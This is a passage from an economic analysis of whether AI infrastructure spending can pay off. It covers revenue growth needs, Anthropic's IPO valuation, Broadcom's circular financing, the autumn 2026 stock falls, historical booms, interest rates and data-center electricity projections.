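| Exponential View's estimates | $535 billion above trend, 2026 | $345 billion, October's yearly pace | 1.6* |

An asterisk marks a ratio calculated here from the source's figures. alphatalon gets a ratio of 28 by counting all of the companies' capital expenditure, including Amazon's warehouses, and leaving out what customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic directly. Much of the remaining difference between the ratios comes from timing. When revenue quadruples in a year, dividing spending for all of 2026 by revenue from the start of the year gives a much higher ratio than dividing it by October's. Dubach found a fortyfold spread in revenue estimates, so a writer's choice of estimate can change the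 ratio by up to a factor of forty.

Comparisons with earlier booms also need to account for how long the assets last. Price of Thinking cites the journalist Derek Thompson's ratios of spending to revenue, which are about four to one for telecoms, two to one for railroads, and six or seven to one for AI in 2025. But rails last a century and fiber lasts decades. At a ratio of 2.8, one year of AI building adds yearly depreciation equal to about 35% of a year's revenue, on the six-year schedule. If the assets lasted 20 years, it would add 14%. So AI could have a lower ratio than telecoms did and still have more depreciation relative to its revenue.

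### How fast revenue would have to grow

To cover twice the depreciation in the earlier table, the industry would have needed about $237 billion of revenue in 2026 if servers last six years, and $440 billion if they last three. In October, revenue was running at $345 billion a year, between the two figures. The required amount rises every year, so revenue has to keep growing to stay above it even on the six-year schedule. The table gives the revenue needed in 2028 and 2030, and the yearly growth from October 2026 that would reach it by the middle of each year.

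| Servers last | AI spending after 2027 | Needed in 2028 | Needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | Flat | $660 billion (48% a year) | $1,070 billion (36%) |
| Six years | Grows 25% a year | $720 billion (55%) | $1,450 billion (48%) |
| Three years | Flat | $1,080 billion (98%) | $1,260 billion (42%) |
| Three years | Grows 25% a year | $1,180 billion (109%) | $1,960 billion (61%) |

The second row is the most useful central case, and it requires revenue to grow about 50% a year. The industry's revenue grew more than 300% in the past year, and even at this autumn's slower pace, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would more than double in a year.

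That starting point is generous, however, because Exponential View's revenue figure includes what developers spend on training, some of which investors pay for. If a quarter of October's pace came from investors instead of users, revenue in the central case would have to grow 84% a year to 2028, or 60% a year to 2030. Spending could also rise faster than assumed. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75% in its next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If AI spending grew at that rate in 2027, the required revenue growth would be 67% a year to 2028, or 54% a year to 2030.

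Bernstein and Cummings set a stricter test that also requires companies to make up for the slow start. The six companies in their analysis would need $520 billion to $850 billion of AI revenue in the next year alone, at least three times this year's. They would need $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion over ten years if building through 2030 is included, which means growth of roughly 35% to 41% a year for the whole decade. The lower total is about as much as these companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

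### Can it keep growing that fast?

The optimists' best evidence is that revenue is growing much faster than spending and customers are still waiting for computing power. Revenue grew 4.2-fold in a year, while the largest companies' quarterly capital expenditure rose 84%. Azhar reports that Microsoft has rationed computing power between its cloud customers and its own products, and that Amazon lost a $10 million contract because it couldn't guarantee capacity. Data centers take 18 to 36 months to build, so much of today's revenue comes from projects that companies started when they were spending far less. Comparing that revenue with this year's spending includes data centers that can't earn anything yet.

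This could happen even as prices fall. Exponential View estimates that a 10% price cut makes customers use 12% to 18% more tokens, which raises revenue by 1% to 6%. If customers stayed equally responsive through a tenfold fall in price, revenue would grow to between 1.6 and 6.3 times its starting level. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling about that fast each year, so even the low end would just cover the central case. But this calculation extrapolates far beyond the small price changes that were measured, and a slightly weaker response would leave revenue short.

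Amazon believes its cloud business can grow more than 40% in each of 2027 and 2028, which is less than the roughly 50% growth that AI revenue would need for the spending to pay for itself. But the forecast also covers ordinary cloud services, so Amazon may expect its AI sales to grow faster.

The pessimists' best argument is about models rather than chips. A leading model is outdated within months, so its developer may have to replace it before it has earned back its cost. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on a model that then earns $1 billion a month after running costs. If customers stay for eight months, the developer makes $2 billion. If they leave after four because a rival releases something better, it loses $2 billion and still has to pay for the next model. Azhar thinks the spending is justified but lists this among the things that could prove him wrong.

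Anthropic's accounts suggest that its current models were earning just about enough to develop their successors. By the stricter measure of its margin, Anthropic kept a little over $60 of every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026 after serving its customers, and it spent $60 on research and development. That left almost nothing for sales staff and administration. Further revenue growth would leave more, unless each new model costs proportionately more to develop.

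Data center owners may have little power over prices. Cahn pointed out in 2024 that a railroad between two cities has something close to a monopoly, while computing is becoming a commodity that customers rent by the hour from the cheapest provider. The recovery in rental prices since then shows that owners can charge more during a shortage, but only until enough new data centers open. Cahn has become somewhat more hopeful because coding agents offer a clearer way to earn back the investment.

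In May 2026, Dubach said he would drop his concern if strictly confirmed AI revenue reached $200 billion by the end of 2026, and would consider the concern confirmed if that revenue was still under $150 billion at the end of 2027. This test is now harder to interpret. His strict total excluded Anthropic's sales because only executives' remarks supported them, but Anthropic's prospectus now gives audited figures. Including them can raise the total sharply without customers spending any more. Dubach also expected about $1.2 trillion of capital expenditure over 2026 and 2027, but the companies are now on course to spend more than $1.7 trillion.

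Bernstein and Cummings add that customers may take longer to adopt AI than the chips will last. In 1900, electricity supplied 5% of the mechanical power in American industry, and it took another 30 years to reach 80%, partly because factories had to reorganize around it. Power stations lasted long enough to be useful after that reorganization, but a server lasts about six years. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would therefore be expensive for whoever is paying for today's chips, even if AI eventually had all the effects they predict.

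## Would a crash show that AI is not transformative?

A crash in AI shares would be fairly good evidence that investors had paid too much, but weak evidence about how AI will affect the economy. British railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, while passenger numbers kept rising. Other booms have ended because the product was poor, so the cause of a crash is better evidence about the technology than its size is.

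### How to recognize a bubble

Prices and investment form a bubble when they exceed what realistic earnings can support. One way to test for a bubble is to estimate the earnings needed to justify a share price and judge whether the company could plausibly reach them.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and by the end of that day the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. If buyers want a return of 10% a year for five years and receive no dividends, Anthropic would have to be worth $2.82 trillion in 2031. The table shows how much revenue Anthropic would need to be worth that much, under two sets of invented assumptions.

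| In 2031 | Hopeful | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value as a multiple of its yearly profit | 25 | 20 |
| Profit needed | $113 billion | $141 billion |
| Profit on each $100 of revenue | $30 | $20 |
| Revenue needed | $376 billion | $705 billion |
| Growth needed from October's $81 billion run rate | 36% a year | 54% a year |

Either growth rate would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue has just grown 13-fold in a year. But few companies of its size sustain either rate for five years, and Anthropic doesn't yet make a steady profit. The price is high, but it isn't obviously a bubble.

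A crash in AI companies' share prices wouldn't settle whether AI is transformative. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001, yet someone who bought at the peak and held for 20 years made about 16 times their money.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked at 40 cases since 1926 in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled in two years, after allowing for the market's overall rise. In 21 of them, the shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years. But average returns after such a rise weren't unusually low, because the industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed. Heavy sales of new shares were one warning sign of a crash. The two largest share sales on record took place in 2026, SpaceX's in June and Anthropic's in November.

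### The case for a bubble, and the reply

Bernstein and Cummings doubt that AI revenue will grow enough to cover the spending, and Burry thinks the cloud companies' current profits are overstated. These criticisms reinforce each other. Nvidia's profits depend on what cloud companies spend, the cloud companies' AI sales depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, and those two pay some of their bills with investors' money. If investors stopped funding them, orders to the cloud companies and Nvidia would fall at once. Shares that look cheap relative to this year's profits could then prove overpriced.

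The business historians Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), list four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- uncertainty about how a technology will make money
- companies whose fortunes depend on that technology alone
- inexperienced investors
- a story about the future that many people believe

Goldfarb told Brian Merchant (2025), in Wired's *AI Is the Bubble to Burst Them All*, that AI fits all four. Anthropic's share sale has since strengthened the fit by letting the general public invest directly in a leading AI developer.

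The best reply to comparisons with the dot-com bubble is that sales have grown along with share prices. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Nvidia was worth $3.6 trillion, about eight times its annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Cisco, which sold internet networking equipment, was worth nearly 30 times its yearly revenue at the peak in 2000. Computing power is also scarce, whereas telecom companies in 2001 had far more cable than they could use.

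That rebuts the claim that prices no longer reflect business results. It is weaker evidence that the results can last, because Nvidia's revenue would fall quickly if its customers stopped building. The evidence for a bubble is strongest among companies that borrow heavily to buy chips.

### One circular deal, step by step

Circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer, makes this harder to judge because it blurs the line between real and manufactured demand. A large recent example involves Broadcom, which designs AI chips and networking equipment. In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing so that Anthropic could use Broadcom's products. The deal works as follows:

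1. A new company, which exists only for this deal, borrows the $63 billion. About $43.5 billion of it is senior debt, which the company must repay first, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Blackstone has committed to lend part of the rest.
2. The new company buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, with deliveries starting in 2027.
3. Anthropic rents the equipment, and the new company uses the rent to repay its lenders.
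4. Broadcom guarantees the value of the equipment to the senior lenders, up to the amount of their loans.

Broadcom takes on much of the risk on the $63 billion, although it doesn't lend the money. Suppose Anthropic stops paying when the new company still owes the senior lenders $30 billion, and the used chips sell for only $18 billion. On the simplest reading of the guarantee, Broadcom pays the missing $12 billion and the junior lenders get nothing. Broadcom would have booked the original sale years earlier.

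The deal is ordinary vendor credit if Anthropic can pay the rent from customer revenue. Carmakers also lend to their buyers, and those loans don't make the demand for cars fake. Assuming Anthropic repaid the full $63 billion over five years at 8% interest, the rent would be about $15.8 billion a year. That is a fifth of its October run rate, so customer revenue could plausibly cover it, although Anthropic has many other computing bills.

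Vendor financing inflates apparent demand when a customer could never have afforded the order from its own sales. Around 2000, the equipment maker Lucent had promised $8.1 billion of financing to its customers, many of them new telecom companies with little income. When some of these customers went bankrupt, Lucent lost the loans and the future orders. Some network owners sold each other similar amounts of capacity, so both sides could report revenue even though no outside customer had paid anything.

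Anthropic is in a much better position than Lucent's customers were, but it could also pay the rent with money from its shareholders. In that case, Broadcom's sales would partly reflect investors' confidence in Anthropic. Broadcom had already guaranteed up to $29 billion in an earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic, so its guarantees may now total more than $70 billion. The credit-rating company Moody's warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short time. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that Broadcom will also lend it up to $42 billion directly to lease chips, and warns of possible conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

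### Why AI shares fell in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6 but had lost all its gains for the year by November 20. It fell in several steps, and the explanations changed. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) covers the fall after the midterm elections, and *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (Inquisitr, 2026) covers the one on November 20. The S&P 500 in the table is an index of large American companies.

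| Date | What happened | Explanations at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October | Shares of Oracle and the neoclouds fell | CoreWeave's debts |
| November 5 | The Nasdaq fell 5.4% and the S&P 500 fell 4% during the afternoon | Democratic election wins, likely rises in interest rates |
| November 19 | Both indexes fell more than 2% | Doubts about the outlook for AI |
| November 20 | The S&P 500 fell 3.7%, the Nasdaq 5.3% and Nvidia 14% | The cost of AI infrastructure and whether it will pay off |

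After the elections, investors expected Democrats to slow data center construction. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium, which would hurt the companies that sell chips even if people found AI as useful as ever. The losses fit this explanation, since Nvidia and Broadcom each fell 9% and the neoclouds 13% to 17%, while Amazon and Alphabet, which buy the chips, fell less than 2%.

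Politics can't explain the whole decline, though. The Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest companies on the exchange, was already more than 10% below its high the day before the vote.

Interest rates probably contributed. The US Federal Reserve raised its rate in September, and by early December traders saw a nearly 90% chance of another rise that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Higher rates make distant profits worth less today. Investors who want a return of 8% a year will pay about $46 for $100 of profit ten years from now. If they want 10%, they will pay about $39, which is about 17% less for the same profit.

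AI stocks can fall for reasons unrelated to whether AI is transformative. War with Iran and attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz moved oil prices sharply, which affected expectations for inflation and interest rates. Changes in those expectations can lower share prices even when the technology's economic prospects are the same.

The fall on November 20 is the most relevant to AI, because investors reportedly worried about whether companies could earn enough from what they were building. AI revenue had also slowed that autumn. But share prices reflect only what investors expect, and users didn't suddenly stop paying. AI shares had begun to recover by December 1.

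### CoreWeave's debts and Anthropic's share sale

CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, shows how a company can be in financial trouble while demand for its product grows. Its revenue rose 168% in the year to the third quarter, to $3.66 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its operating income was $207 million, but it owed $846 million in interest on $46.9 billion of debt and lost $709 million overall.

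CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in the month before those results, and yields on some of its bonds rose above 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). If CoreWeave had to refinance all its debt at 15%, quarterly interest would equal nearly half of its latest quarterly revenue. It is trying to avoid that by borrowing against specific customer contracts, possibly at 7% to 7.5%, and by collecting about $9 billion from customers in advance. The results briefly lifted the shares, which were falling again by November 25, according to the German investment article *CoreWeave-Aktie erneut im Ausverkauf* (2026).

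CoreWeave's contracts for future work grew from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. Their value depends on whether customers can pay, and lenders apparently have doubts about that or about how long the chips will hold their value. If CoreWeave failed, another company could buy its chips cheaply and keep running them, so its lenders could lose heavily with little effect on AI users.

In the same weeks, Anthropic went public and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its expected price range. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, even though the wider market fell more than 2%. Investors were evidently still willing to buy shares in a leading developer while they sold off shares in its suppliers.

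Anthropic's IPO is only slightly better evidence about AI's economic impact than a crash would be. The shares on offer were about 5% of the company, so a small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for the rest. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Such demand would be expected both early in a transformation and near the top of a bubble.

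### What happened after earlier booms

People who expect AI to survive a crash usually point to railways and the internet. Both succeeded, so the table also includes two booms that turned out worse.

| Boom | What companies built | What investors lost | When people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 6,200 miles of line | About two-thirds of the shares' value, 1845–1850 | Almost at once |
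| American telecom fiber, 1996–2001 | About 80 million miles of fiber | About $2 trillion across the telecom industry by 2002 | Less than 5% by 2001, much of the rest over the next decade |
| American plank roads, 1847–1853 | More than 10,000 miles of wooden road | Most of their money | At once, but the roads soon wore out |
| Iridium satellite phones, 1998–1999 | 66 satellites, for about $5 billion | Nearly everything, as the system sold for $25 million | Never at the planned scale |

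British railway investors bought their shares in installments, so they had to keep paying after prices collapsed. Construction spending peaked in 1847, at about 7% of GDP, two years after share prices did. The AI companies' long purchase contracts could similarly keep infrastructure spending going after a crash.

Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* that investors could have seen the losses coming. They expected returns of about 10% a year, and publicly available data already showed that traffic would be too low to provide them. Traffic did grow quickly, from about 67 million passengers in 1850 to about 150 million in 1860. But the new lines had cost too much, and many competed for the same passengers.

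Railways eventually had a large effect on Britain's economy. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, estimates that by 1912 passengers' savings in time and fares were worth about 14% of GDP. Railways supplied roughly a sixth of Britain's productivity growth over the seven decades before 1912.

Telecom companies misjudged demand more badly. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, that is the difference between roughly 2,000-fold and eightfold growth. Engineers also found ways to send far more data through each fiber, which added to the excess capacity. *The Great Telecom Implosion* (Starr 2002) attributes about $2 trillion of the stock market's losses to telecom companies. One of them, Global Crossing, ran up $12.4 billion of debt, and a buyer later took control of it for $250 million.

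Cheap fiber helped broadband and online video spread, but its economic effect is hard to isolate. American productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year before 1995 to about 3% over the following decade, then fell back. Economists attribute much of the increase to information technology as a whole. If the faster growth lasted nine years, it left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been.

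Plank roads were a cheap way to get farm wagons out of the mud. Klein and Majewski's *Turnpikes and Toll Roads in Nineteenth-Century America* describes how more than a thousand companies built them, many expecting the planks to last eight years or more. The planks lasted four or five, and the tolls couldn't pay for new ones. The satellite phone company Iridium went bankrupt within a year of starting service because ordinary mobile phones had become cheaper and more convenient by the time its satellites were working.

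Customers use AI chips as soon as they are available, as they did with railways, but the chips may wear out or become obsolete before they have paid for themselves, as plank roads did. Unlike fiber, most of today's chips would be worth little after ten idle years, so a long slump would leave behind buildings, power connections and know-how, but not much usable computing power.

Even the successes give limited support to people who expect transformation. Railways and the internet were very important, but neither by itself changed output and work on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A crash followed by decades of gradual gains is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology would predict.

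### Perez's theory of booms and crashes

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that a crash usually comes in the middle of a technological revolution. She identifies five of these revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century. During the installation period, investors pour money into a new technology, and eventually speculation takes over. After the crash, governments and companies reorganize. In the deployment period, firms spread the technology through the rest of the economy, using infrastructure that speculators paid for.

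If AI follows the pattern Perez describes for technological revolutions, a crash in AI shares could mean that the most productive years are still ahead. But in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) treats AI as part of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s. On that view, AI belongs to the deployment of an existing revolution, so her account doesn't clearly predict an AI crash.

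Critics have long doubted that the pattern in such theories is real. Rosenberg and Frischtak (1984), in *Technological Innovation and Long Waves*, argued that a theory of this kind has to explain why innovations cluster, why the timing is regular and how changes in one industry spread to the whole economy. They found that existing theories fell short. Perez's later book gives a richer account, but it relies on five cases whose dates historians can adjust after the fact. She has also described the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one turning point, which shows how flexible the scheme is.

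Her sample also starts with technologies that succeeded. It leaves out cases like plank roads and Iridium, so it can't show how often a crash leads to deployment. Success can also follow a boom without a crash in between. Odlyzko (2010) describes an earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, that looked just as reckless but gave good returns to investors who held on.

### What interest rates can show

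Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, propose looking at interest rates instead of share prices. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders have to offer a higher return. A standard equation for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) expresses this:

r = ρ + γg

Here ρ is how much people prefer having money now to having it later, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, gives 31%. Fear that AI will kill everyone would also raise rates, because people have little reason to save money they don't expect to live to spend.

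In practice, people are uncertain. Suppose they see a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% a year after five years, and an 80% chance that it will stay at 2%. With the same values of ρ and γ, the ten-year real rate is:

r = 1% − (1/10) × ln(0.8/1.22 + 0.2/4.10) ≈ 4.5%

The numbers 1.22 and 4.10 are consumption after ten years in each case, as a multiple of its starting level. The rate would be 3% with no chance of transformation, so a 20% chance adds about 1.5 percentage points.

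In 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term rates that markets didn't expect transformative AI within about 30 years. The yield on ten-year US government bonds has since risen, reaching 5.08% on December 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). That is about a percentage point higher than a year earlier, but it includes compensation for inflation. The real yield is about 2.6% if investors expect 2.5% inflation, and about 1.6% if they expect 3.5%.

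Even a clear rise in real rates could have several causes. Governments are borrowing heavily, and the central bank is fighting inflation. AI companies are also borrowing to build data centers, which pushes rates up whether or not the data centers pay for themselves. A speculative boom and an early transformation could therefore both raise real rates.

Looking at rates just after AI news reduces this problem. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. Yields would have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth.

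Interest rates also might not rise even if investors did expect a transformation. People may save more because they fear losing their jobs to AI, or because they want to own as much as possible before their labor loses its value, and more saving pushes rates down. If most of the gains went to a few people, the average saver wouldn't expect to get richer. Real rates of 10% would be hard to explain without some expectation of explosive growth. Rates in late 2026 are ordinary, which is evidence that investors aren't confident of a transformation in the next few years, but they don't rule out a small chance of one.

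### How much a crash should change anyone's mind

This table uses the first section's example, in which a reader gives early transformation a 20% chance and normal technology an 80% chance. All its probabilities are invented. A crash here means AI shares lose half their value within two years.

| What happens | Chance under early transformation | Chance under normal technology | The reader's 20% becomes |
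|---|---|---|---|
| A crash, for any reason | 40% | 50% | 17% |
| No crash | 60% | 50% | 23% |
| A crash, and paid use of AI falls for a year | 3% | 12% | 6% |

The crashes in the first two rows would be weak evidence, because debt, politics or competition could cause them whether or not AI is transformative. The third would be much stronger evidence against transformative AI, mainly because use falls. It is hard to see how AI could be on its way to transforming the economy while its customers were giving it up. But a recession could temporarily cut spending on everything, so the reason for the fall would matter.

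A crash would be much better evidence that AI shares had been in a bubble than that AI is not transformative. If a reader thinks a bubble is 50% likely, and gives a crash within two years an 80% chance if there is a bubble and 30% otherwise, a crash in that period raises the probability of a bubble to 73%. Two years without one lowers it to 22%. But if the shares collapsed because Congress banned new data centers, that would be weak evidence that investors had been unrealistic.

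The share price falls of autumn 2026 justify a smaller change than any of these. The main indexes fell by much less than half, the falls had several causes, and AI shares were already recovering by December. The falls count most against the neoclouds, whose lenders began asking for much higher returns.

A crash could also delay a transformation that was otherwise coming. If better AI depends on ever more computing power, and investors pay for much of it, a loss of confidence would slow progress. OpenAI is probably more exposed than Anthropic, since OpenAI doesn't plan to sell shares to the public until 2027.

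## What does data-center electricity demand add to the evidence?

Data centers worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, or 1.7% of the world's total. The International Energy Agency expects their consumption to double by 2030. Rising electricity use is good evidence that companies are running the equipment they buy, but it is a poor measure of what the computing is worth because the amount of computing done per kilowatt-hour changes so quickly.

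### What a kilowatt-hour measures

Electricity use avoids most of the accounting problems that affect revenue and profit. It doesn't depend on whether a company reports sales gross or net, or on how long it assumes its chips will last. It is also counted only once, whereas three companies may book revenue from the same customer payment. If cloud companies were leaving new chips in warehouses, electricity use wouldn't rise, even though Nvidia's sales would.

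That test is hard to apply, because nobody meters all the world's data centers. The IEA models their electricity use from server shipments, according to its report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), so its global figure partly assumes that companies switch on the servers they buy. Companies' own reports come closer to a measurement. Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used a combined 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than the year before, although the IEA had to infer Amazon's share from figures on water.

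Even perfectly accurate measurements of data-center electricity use wouldn't show whether the computing was useful, because a chip can draw as much power training a model that nobody pays for as it does serving paying customers.

A kilowatt-hour also produces more AI output every year. Spencer and Singh report that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen 30% to 40% a year, and that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. If both trends continue, the same electricity will produce nearly four times as much output of a given quality after one year. But people also move to more demanding uses. Generating a short text with a medium-sized model takes about 0.05 watt-hours of chip energy, while a task for an agent that reasons at length takes about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much.

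### What the IEA projects

Spencer and Singh's central projection is that data centers will use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, projects roughly 1,000 TWh in a scenario based on governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, describes that figure as double the current level.

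The table uses the 950 TWh projection because it comes with a separate figure for AI-focused data centers, which have large numbers of servers built around AI chips. An asterisk marks a number calculated from others. The 2025 split is based on the 40% growth in conventional data centers' electricity use by 2030 projected in IEA's slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The figures for world electricity use come from IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* for 2025 and Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* for 2030.

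| Electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers | 140* | 465 | 27%* |
| Conventional data centers | 345* | 485* | 7%* |
| All data centers | 485 | 950 | 14%* |
| World | 28,600 | 33,600 | 3%* |
| Data centers' share of world use | 1.7%* | 2.8%* | |

AI-focused data centers account for about 70% of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) puts their share in the November projection at about three quarters. These data centers would still use only about 1.4% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 0.5% in 2025.

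These projections depend more on how many servers factories can ship than on how useful AI becomes. Spencer and Singh use industry forecasts in which yearly shipments of AI chips reach 2.2 times their 2025 level by 2030. They expect shortages of memory chips, transformers and gas turbines, and waits of five to ten years for a grid connection in many places, to hold back construction. Growth in electricity use therefore has to slow sharply from its 2025 rate. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% that year. At that pace, they alone would use more than 1,000 TWh in 2030.

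The central projection also implies much less spending than the companies seem to be planning. It corresponds to $3.9 trillion of data-center investment from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. That is only slightly more than the four largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026, so spending would hardly grow after this year. If spending keeps growing, electricity use will probably exceed the projection, unless each new data center costs much more to build.

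### How revenue can grow faster than electricity use

Growth in data-center electricity demand from 485 to 1,000 TWh in five years is about 16% a year, while AI developers' revenue has been at least tripling annually. For both to continue, revenue per kilowatt-hour would have to rise about 2.6-fold every year, or about 2.4-fold if electricity demand grew at the 27% annual rate of AI-focused data centers.

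Revenue per kilowatt-hour rose even faster in 2025. The IEA reports that major model providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, 3.3 times as fast as the electricity use of AI-focused data centers. Some of that growth came from the providers taking a larger share of the world's AI computing, which can't go on indefinitely.

The next table shows what different rates of revenue growth would require if the IEA's projection for 2030 is right. It starts from Exponential View's estimate that the AI industry was earning $345 billion a year in October 2026, and assumes that AI-focused data centers use about 180 TWh this year. That gives roughly $1.90 of revenue per kilowatt-hour.

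| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after four years | Revenue per kilowatt-hour in 2030 | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | $0.9 trillion | $1.90 | about the same |
| 50% | $1.7 trillion | $3.80 | 2 times |
| 100% | $5.5 trillion | $12 | 6 times |
| 200% (tripling) | $28 trillion | $60 | 31 times |

The dollar amounts per kilowatt-hour are rough, since the electricity includes what Google and Meta use for their own products, and some AI runs in conventional data centers, but the changes over time are more reliable. If AI revenue grew 50% a year, about what the spending needs to pay for itself, revenue per kilowatt-hour would have to rise only 19% a year. The IEA's projection is therefore compatible with investors getting their money back. Tripling every year, by contrast, would take AI revenue to more than four-fifths of today's American GDP.

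More efficient chips and software don't necessarily raise revenue per kilowatt-hour. Suppose one kilowatt-hour powers 1,000 AI tasks that sell for 0.2 cents each, bringing in $2. The IEA says the energy needed for an AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so a year later the same kilowatt-hour might power 10,000 tasks. But the price of a given level of AI ability has also been falling about tenfold a year, so those tasks would sell for about 0.02 cents each and still bring in about $2.

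Something else must explain the increase. Customers may be moving to work that is worth more per unit of computing, such as programming with agents. Developers may also be moving computers from training to serving paying customers, or charging more because computing is scarce. Only the first explanation would be much evidence that AI is becoming more valuable to its users.

### Why requests for power overstate demand

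The much larger numbers in the news describe power that data centers might use someday. Capacity is usually given in gigawatts (GW), and one gigawatt of capacity running at full power all year uses 8.76 TWh.

The November *World Energy Outlook* counts 93 giant AI sites that could together draw 50 GW, according to *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids* (Udinmwen, 2026). That is roughly Britain's peak demand, according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (Jiemian News, 2026). At full power all year, the sites would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centers used in 2025. Real use would be lower because owners add servers gradually and often start with a bigger grid connection than they need.

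Requests for grid connections are further removed from actual use. In Texas, requests from large users of electricity grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. About three-quarters of the 2024 requests were for data centers. If that share still holds and Texas connected all of those data centers, running them constantly at full power would use about 1,500 TWh a year, three times what all the world's data centers used in 2025.

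This is partly because a request doesn't commit a company to building anything. A developer that needs 1 GW and is considering three sites may apply at all of them, which adds 3 GW to the queues for one data center. Long waits also give developers a reason to apply before they have tenants, chips or financing. Spencer and Singh say only a "limited and uncertain share" of such projects may go ahead. Many grid operators are now asking for more money up front, which should discourage speculative requests.

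Projects can also fail after a developer has chosen a site. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American data-center projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the American projects that would generate their own power from natural gas have started clearing land or building.

Satellite images are better evidence than requests because they show physical progress. According to the IEA's tracking, the capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, which means it roughly doubled each year. Capacity grew much faster than electricity use, perhaps partly because new sites take time to fill. This growth also makes it hard to argue that the boom consists mainly of announcements.

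### The 1999 forecast for the internet

People have badly overestimated computers' electricity use before. *Dig More Coal—The PCs Are Coming*, a 1999 Forbes article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, predicted that the digital economy would use half of America's electricity within a decade. Mills had estimated that the internet already used about 8%.

Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and colleagues checked the estimate one type of equipment at a time and found it about eight times too high. Mills had assumed, for example, that a typical computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, several times what they actually drew. A fuller study by Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues (2001) found that all American office and network equipment used about 2% of the country's electricity, or 3% including telecom equipment and the manufacture of electronics.

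Efficiency gains then held back growth in data centers' electricity demand for years. Masanet, Koomey and colleagues (2020) found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that computing in data centers rose 550% between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use rose only 6%. Smartphones and cloud software spread through the economy in those years, so nearly flat electricity use was not evidence that digital technology had stopped mattering.

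This time, electricity use is already rising quickly, and one of the main savings of the 2010s is harder to repeat. Older data centers use 50% to 70% more electricity than their computers need, mostly for cooling, while the best large ones use only 10% or 20% more. Cutting this overhead from 60% to 20% reduces a data center's total use by a quarter, but eliminating the remaining 20% would save only another 17%. Chips and software can still improve, though so far people have used the gains to run more AI.

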